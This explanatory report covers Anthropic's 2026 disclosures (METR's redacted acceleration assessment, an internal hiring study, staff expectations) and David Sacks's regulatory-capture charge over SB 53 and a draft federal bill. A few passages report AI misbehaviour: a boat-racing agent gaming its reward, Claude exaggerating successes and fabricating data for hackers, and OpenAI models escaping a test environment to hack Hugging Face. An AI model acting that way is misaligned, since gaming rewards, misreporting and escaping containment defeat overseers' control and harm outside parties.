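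Outsiders can examine the benchmark argument in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the rest is missing. Under the report's stated terms, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR states that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

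That reason is plausible, since rivals would want to know how Anthropic trains its models. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and other experts would especially want to see evidence like that. Without it, readers have to trust METR's judgment. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all. He also backed the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

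METR could also compare what Anthropic tells the public with what it writes internally. Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling in the public version of its August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

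METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The numerical difference is tiny, but the public version left out Anthropic's doubt about whether the figure was above or below two. The public wording also made AI's effect look smaller, which is convenient for a company reporting on its own warning threshold. This is some evidence against the idea that a company preparing to sell shares will always exaggerate its technology.

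METR's access does not appear to have depended on favourable reviews. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report and wrote that "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", criticising among other things the small sample and the framing of a staff survey. Three months later, Anthropic still gave METR's evaluators access, and did so voluntarily. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

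### Anthropic as its own case study

The researchers, data and subjects in the October 2026 employment study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), all came from Anthropic. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), the study drew on personnel records, logs of AI use, calendars, Slack messages, hiring managers' scorecards and interviews with 17 employees. Anthropic had studied its own staff on a smaller scale in August 2025, when it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews (Anthropic, 2025).

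Wilmers and colleagues found that junior employees' share of technical hires fell from 27 per cent in early 2025 to 9 per cent in 2026. By August, the AI agents that employees direct were working six hours for every hour a human worked. The technology outlet 爱范儿 explains in *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) that three agents running side by side for an hour count as three hours, and that six times the hours does not mean six times the output. Wilmers and colleagues report that output per person rose, with more code per engineer and more sales per representative. They present Anthropic as a possible "leading indicator" for the wider economy.

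Junior staff fell from 21 to 14 per cent of the technical departments, but Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out that these are shares of a workforce that tripled. If the technical departments grew as fast as the company did, 100 technical employees at the start, 21 of them junior, would have become 300, 42 of them junior. The number of juniors would have doubled while their share fell by a third.

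AI may still have caused the fall in the share, but data from one company cannot show that it did. A firm that triples in size needs people who can run new teams, and a famous firm can attract experienced engineers who would once have turned it down. Some juniors also get promoted. All of this happened at Anthropic while its staff were adopting better models, and there is no otherwise identical company that grew as fast without Claude to compare it with.

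A study of many employers can avoid part of this problem. In the payroll study that drew on the Economic Index, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for firm-level shocks, meaning anything that raises or lowers employment across a company, such as a surge in investment. They still found a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and the result held when they excluded technology firms.

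Wilmers and colleagues do have some evidence that points more directly to AI. The number of junior employees grew more slowly in roles that used Claude for more complex work. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news summary. These answers are useful because managers know something about why a post stayed empty, but they come from people who build and sell Claude.

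In November, Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 other companies for *Working with AI* (2026). The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which makes the pattern at Anthropic look less unusual. All 58 companies use Claude, though, so there is still no comparison with firms that don't.

### Money and shared belief

Anthropic published the employment study on 16 October and listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November. The company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day's trading, though its value later fell closer to $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). In January, Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had noted, about earlier research, that Anthropic has an interest in presenting its technology as revolutionary to draw users and investors.

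The employment study suits that interest. Customers learn that Anthropic's staff produce more with Claude, and even the bad news for graduates could convince an investor that Claude replaces labour. The timing is weak evidence of intent, since the data run to August and a two-month delay is not unusual. Still, Anthropic's researchers now work for a listed company, and a study that makes Claude look less useful could lower the share price the same day.

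Staff expectations about AI, as well as money, may influence Anthropic's research. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published on the same October day, compared what Anthropic's staff and the American public expect from AI. It surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees in August, mostly with the same questions. Among staff, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of staff, but only 5 per cent of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then.

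Staff and the public reasoned about jobs in much the same way. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. They disagreed mainly about what AI can do. Among people who use AI at work, 59 per cent of staff said it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26 per cent of the public. When the researchers fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 17.1 per cent for staff and 5.4 per cent for the public, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

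Sacher and colleagues attribute the gap to different experience of AI, and they may be right. Anthropic's employees use the newest models all day, often for programming, and METR's assessment supports their impression that progress has sped up. But people who expect enormous change may also be more likely to join Anthropic, which would produce a gap whatever the models can do. Nolan reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, where many already regarded advanced AI as one of humanity's most serious risks.

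Such a belief could affect research even if everyone involved is honest. A manager who is sure that Claude will soon do junior work may stop hiring juniors before Claude can do it. An economist at the same company who shares the belief may then attribute the drop in junior hiring to AI's abilities, when it partly reflects the manager's forecast. Separating research from lobbying does not prevent this, and taking away the researchers' stock options would not either.

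According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic before it went in. Its finding of a doubling is therefore more persuasive than the same number from Anthropic's staff would have been.

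## The charge of regulatory capture

The disputes over the Economic Index and the employment study are about evidence. David Sacks, Anthropic's most prominent critic in Washington, instead accuses the company of frightening people about AI to win laws that hurt its competitors. He first made this charge in October 2025, in reply to an essay by Jack Clark, who was then still running Anthropic's public policy work.

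### The exchange of October 2025

Clark gave the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) as a talk at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and published it in his newsletter on 13 October. In it, he recalled how as a child he saw menacing shapes in his dark bedroom, turned on the light and found a pile of clothes on a chair. He argued that with AI, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

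Clark gave several reasons. For a decade, more computing power had kept producing abilities that surprised him, and he saw no technical obstacle to more of the same. Developers cannot fully explain or predict these systems. In 2016, while both worked at OpenAI, he and Dario Amodei had written about an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game. It never finished the race, because it scored more points by circling, crashing and catching fire. Clark thought a language model trained to be helpful posed the same problem. AI tools had also begun to write parts of the software for their own successors. He was "deeply afraid", though he also expected people to find a solution.

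Clark's proposals were mild by comparison. He named no bill and did not ask for licensing. He wanted AI developers to listen to labour groups and religious leaders, and he urged the public to force companies like his to share economic data, monitor harm to users' mental health and publish details of misaligned systems. But a suspicious reader could see the essay as strategic, since he also said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things".

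Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X the next day. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) described a fight as much about state rules as federal ones.

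Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed a state law only because Congress had made no progress. Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, then called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, noted that Hoffman himself had said Greylock was invested in Anthropic. In his post, Hoffman vouched for Anthropic's character but did not address the point about startups.

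Dario Amodei addressed the charge on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so harming them "makes no sense for us". He said the company had always preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. It had opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because the moratorium offered no federal alternative, and the Senate had rejected that provision 99 to 1.

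Sacks's target throughout was Anthropic's advocacy. He did not dispute any finding of the Economic Index, and Amodei did not cite one in reply.

### What economists mean by capture

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to the economist George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" and not mainly to protect the public. The state can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. A few firms that each stand to gain a lot will organise to get such favours, while the many people who each lose a little will not. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where railways had less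 to fear from road competition.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit even from a rule that raises its own costs. If the rule costs rivals more, they produce less and the market price rises. The firm gains if the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. So the fact that Anthropic must obey the laws it supports does not fully answer Sacks, because Anthropic could still benefit if those laws cost its competitors more.

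Sacks's accusation conflates the claim that Anthropic wants regulation for commercial reasons with the claim that the laws it backs would favour the company. Critics have since added that its research is slanted to help get those laws passed. Each claim needs different evidence, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

### Motive

No internal documents have come to light that discuss regulation as a weapon against competitors, which would be the best evidence of a commercial motive. Clark and Amodei were writing about badly behaved AI in 2016, years before they had a company to protect, so it is hard to believe that they invented the fear as a sales tactic. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called that theory convenient for people who want AI to advance faster. Still, sincere people can also profit, as the economist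 Bruce Yandle illustrated with American laws against Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because they made money from them.

In February 2026, Anthropic also announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) with similar aims. The other side has spent heavily too. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) described super PACs backed by OpenAI and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center counted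 over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterm elections, and treated Anthropic as part of the same problem as its opponents. The donations show how much Anthropic wants these laws, but not whether it is motivated by concern about AI or by profit.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments while working at the White House, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. He denied any conflict of interest. A venture investor gains if startups face fewer rules, just as Anthropic might gain if they faced more, so motive alone is not enough to judge who is right about the laws.

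### Who pays for SB 53

The law behind the quarrel was California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. Anthropic was the only major AI developer to endorse it.

The statute has two thresholds. A company becomes a "frontier developer" if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The duties differ:

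| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes, with summaries of its risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes |
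| Face fines of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. Amodei wrote that the law exempts any company with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He slightly overstates the exemption, since a smaller company that crosses the computing threshold still has to publish reports and disclose incidents.

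Few startups will cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations soon. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the computing alone would cost roughly $140 million. Startups that build products on Claude or train modest models of their own fall far below the threshold.

Sacks's case is stronger than this suggests, because the fixed costs of compliance take a smaller share of a larger company's revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that a risk plan and the staff to run it cost $10 million a year. That share would be 2 per cent for a company with $500 million in revenue, but about 0.015 per cent for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026. Anthropic had also published a safety policy and reports on its models before the law required them, so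 SB 53 added little work for it and more for competitors that had not.

The thresholds could also catch more companies over time, because 10²⁶ operations will cost less as chips improve. The statute requires a state agency to recommend updates to the statutory definitions every year from 2027, although only the legislature can change them. Other states have followed with their own laws, including New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and a large legal department can handle several overlapping laws more easily than a small one.

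But Anthropic and its largest competitors bear most of SB 53's costs. If the law protected big developers from small ones, other big developers should have wanted it too. Yet OpenAI said only after the law passed that it could "live with it", and then backed a campaign against state rules. Endorsing the law also lost Anthropic goodwill in Washington. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that by December 2025 Amodei was meeting officials there to mend relations.

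SB 53 could have given Anthropic a small advantage by raising costs for other large developers that had published less about safety. Those developers are companies like Meta, which can afford the expense, not the startups Sacks said he was defending.

The law may also have been too easy on all of them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell added that late amendments had narrowed the group of employees it protects. An industry softening the law that covers it fits Stigler's account of capture, but it is nearly the opposite of what Sacks had in mind.

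### How the charge changed in 2026

Sacks left his White House post in March 2026 and now helps lead the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He has kept making the accusation, but about different issues. In July the issue was open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). Sacks argued that labelling Chinese open models as products of intellectual-property theft would deter American developers from building on them, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026).

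In August Sacks repeated the phrase "regulatory capture" and warned that a federal regulator would be "a DMV for AI", where models would queue for approval as Americans queue for driver's licenses. Amodei answered that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and help smaller ones. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) grants Sacks's point that big firms find compliance cheaper, but notes that San Francisco has food safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation need not kill competition, but not how much competition would survive in AI, where entering the market costs far more than opening a restaurant.

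In September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive were calling for slower frontier AI development. Sacks told them to slow down on their own and stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He wanted developers to be held in check by product liability (the duty to compensate people whom a product harms) rather than an approval process, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. His argument about a cartel is stronger than the one about SB 53, since antitrust law exists to prevent leading competitors from agreeing to limit output. An agreement to train models more slowly could both reduce danger and protect profits.

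Then, on 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. By Sacks's account, the bill set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). By the earlier arithmetic, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can pay. Whether the bill would cover such a startup would then depend largely on whether it had a revenue threshold like California's. But Anthropic itself proposed the lower compute threshold, a year after Amodei had pointed to SB 53's narrow reach.

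Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. It would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). But the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court, which would have to weigh the harm to the developer. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

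Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft bill put ideas the company had long advocated into legislative language and left out some things it wanted. He promised to revise the part that would override state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill is showing what it would accept.

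The draft is the best evidence so far for the claim that Anthropic seeks laws that favour it. Replacing several state laws, which legislatures could tighten, with a single weakly enforced federal law would suit a large AI developer. It would also suit OpenAI and Google, so it looks more like an industry obtaining its own regulation, as Stigler described, than a plot against startups. Anthropic had said publicly since 2025 that it wanted a federal standard.

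### Whether the research is slanted

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, brought research into the dispute in November 2025. Anthropic had just reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for urgent regulation. LeCun told Murphy he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture", and that they were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence".

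There were real grounds for doubt. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others recognise the attackers or check the account. Anthropic also had to correct its description of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. But the report also acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its successes to the hackers and sometimes made up data, which a company trying to frighten senators might have left out.

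Later events have made the general warning more credible. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. That does not confirm Anthropic's account of the Chinese campaign, but it makes it more plausible that an AI system could carry out most of an intrusion. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a stake, since it had released its leading models for anyone to download. SB 53, the law Anthropic had endorsed, does not forbid anyone to publish a model.

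The espionage report came from Anthropic's threat intelligence staff, who look for misuse of Claude, and the economic and social research should be judged separately. To show that this research is slanted to win laws, critics would need evidence such as shelved studies with reassuring results, or findings that all err toward alarm and that outsiders with comparable data cannot reproduce. Nobody has produced either. The first Economic Index report found that people mostly collaborated with Claude and found no sign that whole jobs were being automated, results unlikely to alarm the public. The 2026 study of hiring at Anthropic is more alarming, but SB 53 and the draft federal bill deal with catastrophes, and a fall in junior hiring does not support requiring companies to report safety incidents.

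The link would be closer if Congress followed Clark's suggestion and required AI companies to share economic data. Anthropic already has the tools and categories to do this, so a law modelled on them would cost it almost nothing. Its competitors would have to catch up, though economists would gain data on many more users than Claude's.

In September 2026, Sacks questioned whether METR was independent of Anthropic, which was the closest he came to attacking the evidence itself. METR's staff were then working inside the company, with free use of its models. But METR's critical review of the February risk report is good public evidence that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic.
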